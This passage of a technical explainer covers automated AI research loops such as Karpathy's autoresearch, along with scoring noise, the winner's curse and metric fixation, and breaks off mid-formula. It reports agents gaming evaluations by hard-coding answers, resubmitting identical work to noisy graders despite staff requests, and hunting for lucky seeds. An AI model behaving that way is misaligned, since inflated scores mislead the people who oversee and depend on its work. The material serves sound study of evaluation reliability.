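# Causal hypothesis generation by AI agents in automated research loops

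## How an automated research loop works and what a score tells it

In an automated research loop, an AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) repeatedly changes a program, runs it, receives a result and decides what to try next, usually with nobody watching. Each version the agent submits is called a candidate. In most loops the result is a scalar score, a single number that an evaluation program computes for the candidate, and the agent builds on the changes that improve the score. People have used these loops to speed up the training of language models, write faster code for graphics processors and find new constructions in mathematics.

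A score shows whether a candidate did better on one evaluation, but not why. An agent that sees little else can end up fitting the evaluation instead of solving the problem. Researchers have therefore tried adding causal hypothesis generation to this cycle. The agent names the mechanism through which it expects a change to work, makes a prediction that would be false if a rival explanation were correct, and then tests that prediction. How much this can add depends on how much the agent already learns from the score alone.

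### Karpathy's autoresearch

A small loop that shows all the parts is the one that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released as *autoresearch* (2026) in March of that year. It gives an agent a real but miniature setup for training a language model on one graphics processor, and lets the agent experiment overnight. Three files matter:

- `prepare.py` holds the data preparation, the fixed constants and the evaluation. Nobody changes it, and the agent in particular may not.
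- `train.py` holds the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the model's weights) and the training loop. The agent edits only this file, but may change anything in it.
- `program.md` holds instructions to the agent in ordinary English. The human edits this one, and Karpathy describes that as the human's real programming job.

Each training run lasts five minutes by the clock, not counting startup, so the loop can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. The fixed time makes very different candidates comparable on one machine, but not across machines, because a faster processor does more training in five minutes.

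The only score is validation bits per byte, `val_bpb`: the average number of bits that the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. If the validation text has $N$ bytes and the model gives its $i$-th token (a word or piece of a word) probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{val\_bpb} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i -\log_2 p_i .$$

A lower score is better. The score is calculated per byte rather than per token so that it stays comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, an undated walkthrough of the code, gives the size of the validation text as 40 × 524,288 tokens, or about 21 million.

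The loop itself is short:

1. The agent runs `train.py` unchanged to get a baseline score.
2. It edits the file to try an idea and commits the edit to Git, a system that stores every version of the code.
3. It runs the new version for five minutes and reads off the score.
4. It writes a line in a results table, with the score and a short description of the idea.
5. If `val_bpb` fell, the edit stays and becomes the base for the next one. If not, the agent reverts to the previous version. Then it goes back to step 2.

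A modified copy of *autoresearch* for Apple computers has a good example of such instructions. The agent must not pause to ask whether it should continue ("If you run out of ideas, think harder"), and it should weigh added complexity against the size of a gain. It must also send the training output to a file so that the text does not fill its context window. Unless a run crashes, the agent therefore sees only a handful of numbers from five minutes of training.

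According to *Autoresearch*, a set of study notes on the project, about 700 experiments over two days yielded some 20 surviving changes. Together, these cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated tuning of machine-learning systems that Google and Microsoft had used for years (Fortune, 2026). They have a point about the outer loop, which is ordinary hill climbing. The new part is using a language model to propose the steps, because it can write new code and draw on what it has read, while a tuner usually searches a space that a person laid out beforehand.

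Later loops are much bigger. The company Prime Intellect set many models to work for days on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in training a small language model quickly. The best model, Fable 5, cut the number of training steps from 3,290 to 2,726, compared with a human record of 2,600. Prime Intellect found that no run produced a fundamentally new method and that the models differed in how they interpreted noisy results.

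Autoresearch gives an agent favourable conditions. In *pAI/MSc*, a report on a system that drafts papers in machine-learning theory, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) attribute many recent successes of agents to a bounded domain, short evaluation loops and an automatic objective. Autoresearch has all three, with one editable file, five-minute runs and `val_bpb` as the objective. Open-ended research weakens each condition, and no number available within days measures whether a theory is new, correct and worth having. So whatever an agent fails to learn from the score in autoresearch will probably be even harder to learn elsewhere.

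### Keeping a population of programs

Karpathy's rule keeps only the current best version, while evolutionary program search keeps many. The best-known evolutionary system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a language model that generates variations on programs, paired with a deterministic evaluator that runs and scores each one. Better-scoring programs go back to the model as material for the next generation.

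In *ThetaEvolve* (2025), a database stores past programs with their results. For each attempt, the system samples a parent program and perhaps a few others, and puts them in the model's prompt with their scores and a description of the task. The model rewrites parts of the parent's code, and the evaluator scores the resulting program. When the database is full, the system ranks the programs by score or by diversity and deletes some. A program that scores worse than the best one so far can therefore stay in the database and lead to better ones, whereas Karpathy's loop would have reverted it immediately.

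The population helps a search escape dead ends but does little to explain why a score rose. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems and point out that the same rise in score can come from a new algorithm, from retuning an old one, from recombining ideas the model already knew, or from overfitting to the evaluator. They sorted the edits into nine types. Tuning numerical settings was the most frequent, but edits that changed the program's architecture or efficiency were more likely to help. Most edits fell under several types, so a single step in these searches usually combines several changes.

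### What one number leaves out

`val_bpb` is an average over millions of tokens, so it doesn't show where a change helped. If an edit lowers it by 0.002 on nine tenths of the text but raises it by 0.010 on the remaining tenth, which is computer code, the overall score improves by 0.0008. The agent keeps the edit, with no sign that the model has become worse at code.

Two runs of the same program can also give different scores, because training starts from random weights and may see the data in a different order. *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of language models that reuse their own layers, put the standard deviation between repeated runs at 0.00131 bits per byte with the optimizer AdamW and 0.00062 with another, Muon. If the threshold is two standard errors, a difference between two single runs counts as noise when it is below 0.0037 with AdamW or 0.0017 with Muon. The agent in the Apple version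 of autoresearch has instructions to "definitely keep" an improvement of 0.001 that comes from deleting code. The training setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of that size between two single runs could easily be luck. Keeping simpler code that does no harm may be sensible anyway, but it becomes a problem if the agent concludes that the deletion helped. Even the sign of a difference can change between runs. When *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compared a new design with a standard one under three random seeds, the differences in loss were −0.0047, +0.0011 and −0.0064.

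Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, a paper on how to pay contributors to open research contests, tested an edit that changes no computation. Using a version of autoresearch on a Mac mini, they renamed one variable in the code and compared 20 runs of the renamed program, each with a fresh run of the original. The renamed version scored better in 8 of the 20 pairs. Each run trained for only about 20 optimizer steps, so the size of the noise (a standard deviation of 0.016) does not carry over to a fast processor.

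Karpathy's rule is stricter than that check, because each candidate has to beat the best score so far rather than a fresh run of the old program. Only one of the 20 renamed runs beat the best of five earlier runs of the original. Zanolini and Le give the general formula: after $r$ useless edits, the next useless edit beats the stored best with probability $1/(r+2)$, since its run must score highest among $r+2$ equally good ones. Over a night of 100 useless edits, this gives an average of about four apparent improvements, regardless of the size of the noise. Useless edits can therefore survive when the score is noisy, although the study notes on autoresearch call the procedure exact because "only improvements survive". The rule may also reject a small real improvement if an earlier lucky run has set the record.

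The last gap concerns which part of a change caused the improvement. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports a 38.7% improvement on a training task based on nanochat, the code Karpathy simplified to produce his own. The agents had fit more training text into the allotted budget and added a small refinement to the model's output layer. The figure would be the same whether nearly all of the improvement came from the extra text or a good share came from the refinement, and someone who wants to reuse the recipe where text is scarce would need to know which. Repeating the runs can settle whether a gain is noise, but not which part of the change produced it. That requires a different experiment, which the vocabulary of causal inference helps identify.

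### Interventions, confounders and bundles

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a smaller batch (the amount of text that the model processes before each update of its weights) improves the score in a five-minute run. Write $B$ for the batch size, $D$ for the model's depth in layers, $T$ for the number of updates that fit into five minutes, and $Y$ for `val_bpb`. A structural causal model consists of a graph of which variables affect which, with an equation for each variable. Here the equations might be

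$$T = f(B, D, U_1), \qquad Y = g(B, D, T, U_2),$$

where $U_1$ stands for variation in the machine's speed and $U_2$ for the random seed. In the graph, arrows run from batch size and depth to the number of updates, and from all three to the score. A smaller batch can thus affect the score by making room for more updates, and also directly, by making each update noisier.

An intervention sets a variable on purpose. The notation $do(B = b)$ means that the experimenter fixes the batch size at $b$, whatever would otherwise have determined it, and leaves the other equations alone. The average effect of halving the batch from $b$ to $b/2$ is then

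$$E[Y \mid do(B = b/2)] - E[Y \mid do(B = b)],$$

with the average taken over seeds and machine variation. One run of each version gives a single noisy draw of this difference.

Inferring the effect from past runs is riskier. If the agent tried small batches mostly late in the night, after the code already had a dozen other improvements, the results table would show small batches alongside low `val_bpb` even if batch size made no difference. The version of the surrounding code is a confounder, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. The agent can remove this confounder by changing only the batch size in one fixed version of the code.

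Each pass through a research loop is in fact an intervention, which puts the agent in a better position than an analyst who has only observational data. But the variable that it sets is the entire program. Running a candidate amounts to $do(P = p')$, where $p'$ is the full text of the new `train.py`, and the comparison with the old score estimates the effect of replacing all of $p$ with all of $p'$. If the edit halved the batch and the depth together, the expected improvement is

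$$\Delta = g_B + g_D + h_{BD},$$

where $g_B$ and $g_D$ are the gains from each change alone and $h_{BD}$ is the interaction, meaning whatever the two give together beyond the sum of their separate gains. The agent has one measurement and three unknowns. A good score is compatible with one change doing all the work, and also with one of them doing harm that the other outweighs.

Zanolini and Le separated the effects of three changes by training the model on their Mac with every combination of them: halving the batch size, halving the depth setting, and doubling one of the learning rates (which control how far each update moves the weights). Halving the depth lowered `val_bpb` by 0.353, and halving the batch size lowered it by 0.121. Doubling the learning rate had an estimated gain of −0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.017 to 0.013, so they detected no effect. An agent that made all three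 changes in one edit would almost certainly have seen a large improvement, kept all three, and recorded the doubled learning rate as part of a success.

In their runs, the original program completed only 20 updates in five minutes, while versions with a smaller batch, a smaller model or both completed between 38 and 133. The smaller model may have won largely because it got more updates in the time allowed, in which case its advantage could shrink or reverse in a longer run. Holding the number of updates fixed would show how much of the gain remains, but the ordinary loop never makes this intervention on $T$.

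The interaction was much harder to measure than the separate gains. Zanolini and Le predicted in writing that it would be clearly positive, then repeated the batch and depth part with ten new seeds for each of the four combinations. The estimate was 0.071, but the interval, from −0.014 to 0.155, included zero, so the prediction failed. One reason was that the changed programs were noisier. The standard deviation was 0.011 for the original and 0.112 with both changes. In planning, they calculated that measuring an interaction worth one percent of the baseline score takes 33 runs of each combination, or 132 in all. At five minutes a run, that is eleven hours, enough time for Karpathy's loop to try about 130 new ideas.

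## Memorised answers and lucky scores

A candidate can overfit a metric by getting a score that it would not earn again. Suppose that higher scores are better. Let $S(c)$ be the score that candidate $c$ received, and $\mu(c)$ the average it would receive over new test items and new runs. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) calls the difference $S(c) - \mu(c)$ the candidate's inflation. Inflation averages zero for a candidate picked without looking at its score, but it is usually positive for a candidate picked by a search.

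Memorisation can inflate a candidate's score when the candidate contains information about the particular test items, such as their answers. Selection on noise can also inflate it, when chance raises the score and the loop keeps the candidate for that reason. The two need different checks because a memorised answer works every time someone reruns the same evaluation, while a lucky training run usually does worse when repeated.

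### Answers written into the code

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents a task from a real app that checks how well people have memorised the Quran. The program has to work out from an automatic transcript which verses someone recited and split the transcript by verse, or decline if the recording is not a recitation. Four of the 258 recordings were not recitations. The score is the sum of three errors (wrong verses, words assigned to the wrong verse, and failures to decline), so lower is better. A program that always declines gets 2.0.

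The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each did three runs, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour per run, and kept a change only if the score improved. Neither could edit the evaluation, so memorisation was the only way to exploit it.

Claude's runs ended with a mean error of 0.0783 and Codex's with 0.0071. All six runs independently arrived at the same basic algorithm, which standardises the spelling, uses short word sequences to find the right chapter, and aligns the transcript with the text. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments. At that point Codex was only modestly ahead, with errors of 0.026 to 0.044 against Claude's 0.062 to 0.088, and it gained the rest of its lead afterwards.

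Much of that later gain came from special cases. Verses in this dataset have six-digit identifiers, so Askarbekuly and colleagues could count how many identifiers each final program contained. The Codex programs contained 39, 19 and 41, and Claude's contained none. The count would include legitimate constants, such as the first verse of a chapter. But one Codex program mapped a single garbled transcript straight to its verse, which can only help with that recording. This was easy to do because the evaluation's failure report printed the correct verses whenever a program got a recording wrong. Two Codex runs scored better than the official answers (0.0050 and 0.0061, against about 0.008), which was possible because two recordings had inconsistent labels.

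Claude refused to add such cases and described its remaining failures as "structurally unwinnable". However, the instructions did not forbid what Codex did, and three runs of one version of each agent are weak evidence of how either would behave on another task.

For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues split the recordings into 151 for the agents to work on and 107 for a held-out test. They removed the correct verses from the failure report. They told both agents about the held-out test and said that memorised answers would not transfer to it. They also gave each run a clean copy of the project, after a Codex run had read old logs and a Claude run's unfinished solution in the shared Git history.

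Codex's final programs no longer contained memorised verses, and they did better than Claude's on the held-out recordings, with a mean error of 0.085 against 0.121 when failures to decline are excluded. Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected Codex's work to transfer badly. Codex's full score was worse than Claude's, at 0.251 against 0.121, because of a single mistake. The held-out set had only two recordings that were not recitations, so accepting one of them carried a penalty of 0.5.

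The agent that had memorised answers also wrote the better general algorithm, at least for this task. The first study could not have shown this, because it had no held-out recordings. Even without memorisation, the working score was unreliable. Two Codex runs scored below 0.01 on the recordings they worked with but 0.087 and 0.079 on the held-out ones, roughly ten times worse. The extra tuning was wasted effort, but it did no visible harm.

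Askarbekuly and colleagues' design can't show that the warning about the held-out test stopped the memorisation, because four things changed at once. One change removed the correct verses from the failure report, so Codex may have had nothing to copy. They acknowledge the problem and call for a factorial design (one that varies the changes separately) to find out which changes mattered, yet in their conclusion they write that "literal memorization vanishes with one paragraph of disclosure". Six more runs with two other coding tools also produced no memorised verses under the new rules, but nobody had tried those tools under the old ones.

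### Resubmitting until the score comes up

An agent can also exploit noise without writing any answers into its code. In August 2026 Arcadia Impact, an AI safety research organisation, described three tasks it had given to groups of four to six Claude agents, which usually worked for about 16 hours. A hidden evaluation scored each finding the agents submitted, and a leaderboard showed the results.

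In the most open-ended task, the agents had to gather evidence for an essay, which a language model graded. They soon decided that the grades were noisy and began submitting the same text repeatedly, hoping for a lucky one. After about 150 submissions, the essay had barely changed. The staff asked them to go back to doing research, but the agents kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. A second attempt, with a different Claude model and no interventions, had much the same result. One agent in that attempt restarted with an empty context and collected new data for a while, but it went back to trying to maximise its score after losing first place on the leaderboard.

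Another task was to teach a model new associations without damaging its other abilities. The best score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The agents' answers to questions during the run showed that one of them had decided the metric was "noise-dominated" and then made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row.

The remaining task asked for a training method whose effects would survive further training. The agents reached the maximum score almost at once, then built harder tests of their own, used these to improve their methods, and found one that worked. Arcadia Impact considered this by far its most successful run, and a repeat went about the same way. It attributes the success to the agents being free to pursue the purpose of the task once they could not raise the score. This may be right, but the three tasks differed in many other ways,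 and in this one the agents could fairly easily make a stricter test themselves.

Arcadia Impact's hidden metric scored every submission and decided the ranking, so it helped select the candidates even though Arcadia Impact called it "held-out". Telling an agent about a genuine held-out test may not stop it from chasing lucky scores either. One programmer asked Claude Fable to write an image-processing algorithm and said in the instructions that only a separate hidden test counted, but the agent's last 13 submissions were all variations of one algorithm with different random seeds.

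In a milder case from the early autoresearch experiments, one session kept a change of the random seed from 42 to 137 as an improvement, but the same seed did not help in a later session. Other gains also failed to replicate, and Karpathy commented that "these things are fragile", as adlrocha reports in *Auto-research*.

### How much luck can add

Take $n$ candidates that are all equally good, with true value $\mu$. Let candidate $i$ score $\mu + \sigma Z_i$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and the $Z_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If $M$ is the largest of the $Z_i$, the best score exceeds the true value by $\sigma E[M]$ on average. For any $t > 0$,

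$$e^{t E[M]} \le E\left[e^{tM}\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} E\left[e^{tZ_i}\right] = n\, e^{t^2/2}.$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $E[M] \le \ln n / t + t/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln n}$, so

$$\sigma E[M] \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \ln n}.$$

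People often use this bound as an estimate, but it is too high, especially for small $n$. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a much closer formula, $E[M] \approx (0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$.

| Equally good candidates ($n$) | Average excess of the best score | Bound $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ |
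|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03σ | 1.67σ |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 2.35σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 3.03σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ | 4.29σ |

LoopTitan measured a variation of 0.00131 bits per byte between repeated runs. With that much noise, the best of 100 equally good candidates would look about 0.0033 better than it is. A night of useless edits in Karpathy's loop would produce about four apparent improvements, which together add up to about the same amount. This excess grows slowly with the number of candidates but in direct proportion to the noise, so halving the noise reduces it far more than halving the number of attempts.

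Real candidates are not equally good, and then the winner partly deserves its score. If the true values also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation $s$, the winner's score is too high by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}}\, E[M]$$

on average, which is a special case of a formula in Hu and Tang's paper. For 100 candidates this comes to 1.8σ if $s = \sigma$, and 0.8σ if $s = 3\sigma$. The problem is therefore likely to be worst late in a search, when the agent has used up its big ideas and is comparing candidates that hardly differ.

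Hu and Tang also measured the effect by having small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' requests, and solving school maths problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of test items. With 16 test items, the final instruction's score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

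The effect was clearest when a newer model started from an instruction that was already competent. On the two sorting tasks, the reported gains from loops with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other. Hu and Tang studied instructions rather than programs and did not examine coding agents, so the effect sizes may not carry over to those settings. However, the basic statistics do not depend on what the candidates are.

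Picking the highest score can mislead even without a loop. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, had a model write programs that find recurring patterns in DNA, each in a single attempt without feedback. Smith then selected programs by their scores on 15 artificial datasets. In a pool of 114 programs, picking from more of them made the winner worse on 53 real datasets, because a defective program had the highest score on the artificial ones. In another pool, which had no such program, the winner's held-out score levelled off without declining. A similar decline occurred in one of Smith's longer loops, where the held-out score went from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as the working score rose. Luck probably explains only part of these results, since artificial and real data differ in kind and a metric can fail to reflect the goal even when measured exactly.

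### Remedies that need no explanation

The most direct remedy is to score the final candidate on data not used in the search. Hu and Tang scored the original and the current instruction on 64 unused items, which removed the average bias from the loop's reported gain. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points, which is as large as a typical gain. Hu and Tang calculate that distinguishing gains of a few points from noise would take a few hundred items.

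A held-out test keeps working only as long as its results do not influence the search. *SoL-Pi* (2026) describes a research loop for making the software around an AI agent more efficient. The loop runs the held-out test only after the candidate is final, and rejects a candidate that fails, with no further round of optimisation. Starting a new search after every failed test would in effect be searching on the test set.

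Even careful researchers use up some of their held-out data by making decisions with it. Askarbekuly and colleagues used held-out results to choose the program that now runs in their app, so its error of 0.079 is the best of several and probably slightly too low. They acknowledge this, and it hardly matters next to the 0.760 of the hand-built system that the program replaced, though it would matter for a lead of 0.01. Using new items for every decision would avoid the problem, but 258 carefully labelled recordings are much harder to replace than ordinary text. It may not improve the search either. In the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, with three runs, the final gain did not rise.

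Testing on fresh data also can't show whether a model scored well because of its training recipe or a lucky run. A model trained with a lucky seed may really be slightly better, even on new text, although its recipe is no better than the old one. Only retraining with other seeds can reveal this. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training recipes for a language model, the variation between training runs was about twice the error from having a limited number of test items, so a bigger test set would have left most of the uncertainty in place.

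Averaging $m$ runs of each candidate reduces the training noise from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. With a budget of 100 runs, an agent could test 100 ideas once or 25 ideas four times each. If none of the ideas is any good, testing 25 ideas four times each lowers the winner's expected inflation from 2.5σ to about 1.0σ, but the agent tests only a quarter as many ideas. Repeating only the winner takes fewer runs, but it works only if the agent discards the score that made it the winner. According to Prime Intellect, the NanoGPT speedrun requires results to clear a statistical noise floor, which also guards against seed hunting.

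Measuring that noise floor also requires repetition. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, gave an untrained model the same 200 maths problems twice. With one answer per problem, the model seemed to have learned 6 problems and forgotten 9. They also compared the untrained model with itself to check a common measure of how many previously unsolved problems a model can now solve. In one comparison, requiring two correct answers instead of one reduced the false gains to zero, but over 110 such comparisons the false rate was 5.8%. Repetition cannot expose a memorised answer, because it scores equally well every time.

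A loop could also require statistical evidence before accepting a change. The test in *PACE* (2026) compares a candidate with the current version item by item and limits the chance of a false acceptance to a chosen rate. But that limit applies to each decision separately, so at a rate of 5%, 100 useless candidates could still lead to up to five false acceptances on average, while Karpathy's simple rule accepts about four. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules over complete runs, and none reliably beat keeping whatever scored best. On question sorting with 16 items, one standard test lost 7 points of real improvement with one model and 12 with another, presumably because it also rejected changes that helped.

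Another approach is to give the searcher less feedback. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied prediction contests, in which people submit guesses for hidden labels, see a score and try again. They describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits $k$ random sets of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that got at least half the labels right, and takes a majority vote among them on each label. The error of this vote on the $n$ labels used for the leaderboard falls below one half by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, even though the vote is no better than chance on new items.

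The proposed remedy, the Ladder mechanism, publishes only clear improvements. Let $R_{t-1}$ be the error currently on the leaderboard, and $R_S(f_t)$ the measured error of the new submission $f_t$. If $R_S(f_t) < R_{t-1} - \eta$, where $\eta$ is a fixed step, the leaderboard shows the new error, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it shows $R_{t-1}$ again, so the submitter can't tell whether the submission narrowly missed the threshold or failed completely.

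This works because errors lie between 0 and 1, so the published number can fall only about $1/\eta$ times. After $t$ submissions, all the feedback fits into about $(1/\eta + 2)\log(4t/\eta)$ bits, which limits how much anyone can learn about the hidden labels. With a suitable $\eta$, the gap between the published error and the lowest true error among the submissions so far is, with high probability, at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. For $n = 4{,}000$, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the attacker's $\sqrt{k/n}$ by ten, but the Ladder's bound by only about 1.1.

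Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on the platform Kaggle, using a version of the mechanism that sets its own step size. The ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's. That contest had seen little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the mechanism does little harm.

The Ladder has some limitations for research agents. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A group of agents that share their results would therefore need either far more data or a single Ladder for the whole group. The theory also covers luck in the hidden labels but not in training, so an agent can still resubmit the same recipe with new seeds until a run beats the previous best score by more than the step size.

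The Ladder also hides real improvements that are smaller than its step, and a loop like autoresearch may depend on accumulating many of those. After most experiments, the agent would see only the old number. This protects the score but gives the agent even less evidence about why a change helped or failed.

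## When an accurate score prefers the wrong candidate

Fresh test data, repeated runs and mechanisms like the Ladder all make a score more accurate. They don't help if the score measures something other than what people wanted. A candidate can then overfit the metric without memorising answers or getting lucky.

Let $V(c)$ be how good candidate $c$ really is for its purpose, on the same scale as the score. With $S(c)$ as the score it received and $\mu(c)$ as its average over new test items and runs,

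$$S(c) - V(c) = [S(c) - \mu(c)] + [\mu(c) - V(c)].$$

The first bracket is inflation from memorisation and luck, which testing on enough new items and runs removes. The second bracket doesn't shrink with more data, because $\mu(c)$ is already what unlimited data from the same evaluation would give. An inversion occurs when the score ranks a worse candidate above a better one, so $\mu(a) > \mu(b)$ although $V(a) < V(b)$.

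*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) calls the distance between the score and true quality, $V$, the proxy-quality gap, and treats it as a property of the evaluator. On this view, an agent that optimises hard can exploit the gap without intending to cheat. The paper connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. It also cites a proof that an agent optimising a limited set of measured qualities must neglect the qualities left out. $V$ rarely has a formula, so people usually discover that the score has preferred the wrong candidate by looking at something the score omits.

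### The fire model

The term "inversion" comes from Srinivasan and Paragiri's *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026). They asked an agent running GPT-5.5 to improve the part of the Ecosystem Demography model, a simulation of the world's vegetation, that predicts how much land burns. The agent had to find one formula for the whole world, using inputs such as dryness, rainfall, temperature and plant productivity. It could not write rules for particular regions or use latitude and longitude.

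The existing model predicted too much fire in several regions where little burns. The obvious repair is to add a term that lowers the predictions, but it can also lower them in places that do burn, such as boreal forests. In one run, the agent produced two versions of this idea, one tuned more aggressively than the other. Higher scores are better.

| Candidate | Global score | Change in boreal score |
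|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

An agent that kept the highest global score would choose the aggressive version and lose much of the model's accuracy in boreal forests.

The global score hides this loss because it is an average, like `val_bpb`. Suppose the boreal regions carry 5% of the weight. The aggressive version does 0.082 worse there than the gentler one, but this worsens its global score by only 0.0041. If it does about 0.005 better on average everywhere else, its global score is still 0.0007 better.

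Srinivasan and Paragiri write that in an inversion the score "points the wrong way", but their numbers support a slightly weaker claim. They say the gap of 0.0007 is within the noise, so the two candidates were practically tied, and another evaluation might have reversed their order. Still, a more precise global score would not have revealed the boreal damage.

An audit of each serious candidate revealed the damage. The audit records where the candidate helps, harms or changes nothing. It must also propose which conditions in the inputs separate the helped places from the harmed ones, and include a small test of that proposal. A separate program monitors the run and, once the results are complete, sends a summary to a language model that acts as a judge. On the judge's advice, the program can demote a candidate the agent would have accepted, or reopen a run the agent had ended. In this run,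 the judge rejected the aggressive version because of its regional results, and the gentler one won.

The judge used the same model as the agent, so a difference in capability can't explain the reversal. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that the agent that produced the candidates should not make the decision. That seems sensible, and an agent with demanding instructions but no outside judge found a real mechanism but still damaged the boreal regions. However, none of their three conditions gave the agent the full audit and let it decide, so the audit may have mattered more than the judge's independence. The clearest evidence also comes from a single run, and they leave open how often the outside judge would change the result.

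The audit depends on someone dividing the world into the right regions. In other problems, the parts that matter may not be places. An algorithm for mapping the universe, for example, could improve on average while getting worse at the largest structures, and a table of results by region of the sky might not show the decline. An agent that knew why a change helps would know where to look for harm. If a new term lowers predicted fire whenever the soil is cold, for example, the agent should check places with cold soil and frequent fires.

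### Metric fixation in production

Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, report on twelve weeks of using Karpathy's method at Amazon, with more than 220 experiments on two parts of a book recommendation system. One part sorts millions of books into groups, subgroups and smaller subgroups. Its main score was

$$0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3,$$

where $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ measure how similar the books within a group are at each of the three levels.

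The agent found that it could raise this score by allowing more groups, since smaller groups contain more similar books. The score was correct, because the books in each group were more alike, but at the deeper levels the groups shrank to single books, which made the hierarchy useless for browsing. Chandran and colleagues call this metric fixation.

They responded by restricting the number of levels and adding a measure of how usable the groups were. They also showed the agent several secondary measures, explained in its instructions why each one mattered, and checked the results themselves between runs. The agent then took the secondary measures into account, and the staff caught problems earlier, but none of the 15 runs met the targets for similarity, genre consistency and group size all at once. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the goals conflict and that tuning could not reconcile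 them, and a person designed a separate step to process the groups afterwards. About 150 failed experiments gave the staff a reason to try another approach, but they don't prove that conclusion, especially as the agent was still optimising a single number.

Chandran and colleagues note that the agent never questioned the metric, and they call teaching agents to do so an open problem. But the agent couldn't change the evaluation, and they don't describe asking it to look for flaws, so it is unclear whether it was unable to see the problem or had no reason to mention it.

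The other part of the system recommends books similar to one the customer has bought. Its score, Recall@6, is how often the customer's next purchase is among the six closest books. For this part, the researchers added two reviewing agents. The Code Fixer repairs programs before they run, and corrected 14 bugs in its first pass. The Criticizer suggests a new direction when progress stalls. The hand-tuned system scored 3.79%, and the original agent reached 4.17%. Adding the Code Fixer raised this to 5.48%, and then adding the Criticizer raised it to 6.90%. The last figure comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates, and the average was 6.18%. Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from extra time, because they added each reviewer later in the project.

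It was neither reviewer's job to check whether the score was the right one. Chandran and colleagues say that this part could not suffer from metric fixation because it had only one target. But a single target can also be wrong, and the error is harder to notice with nothing to compare it against. Recall@6 is a stand-in for what customers do, and the team had not yet tested the new recommendations on customers.

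The same agent did once act on something other than its score. The hand-tuned system covered only about 17% of the books, because the rest had no record of being bought together with another book. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed this gap in the data statistics and added a way to place the remaining books using their text. Coverage rose 5.8-fold, but recall did not improve. According to Chandran and colleagues, the agent could do this only because its instructions included those statistics.

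*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes another loop that changed course when two of its measures diverged. The system trained a 30-billion-parameter model for a reasoning contest. Its internal score rose to between 0.93 and 0.94, while its score on the contest's public leaderboard stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. Most of the internal gain came from one weak subject, equations. The loop then rewrote its search policy to favour changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score, and finished at 0.86, one point behind the best human entry.

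Shi and colleagues present this as the loop discovering that its measure had become misleading. That is fair, but people had given the loop a fixed set of rules that it could not edit. These rules made the leaderboard authoritative and treated any gap between the two scores as a warning. The loop stopped relying on its measure because of these rules, so it would not have noticed if the leaderboard itself had ranked a worse candidate above a better one.

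### Improving the score

The most direct solution to a faulty evaluator is a better one. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) combined many imperfect scores into one. Their agents designed programs for a standard logic problem, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. Large problems take a lot of computation, so an expert's scoring formula predicted performance on them from smaller ones. The formula ranked a program tried only on problems with up to 320 variables second out of 414, above one that had solved problems with 1,810 variables.

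Zhang and colleagues had language models write further scoring functions, for a total of 42, and gave function $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\max(\tilde\tau_i, 0) \times 0.9^{a_i}.$$

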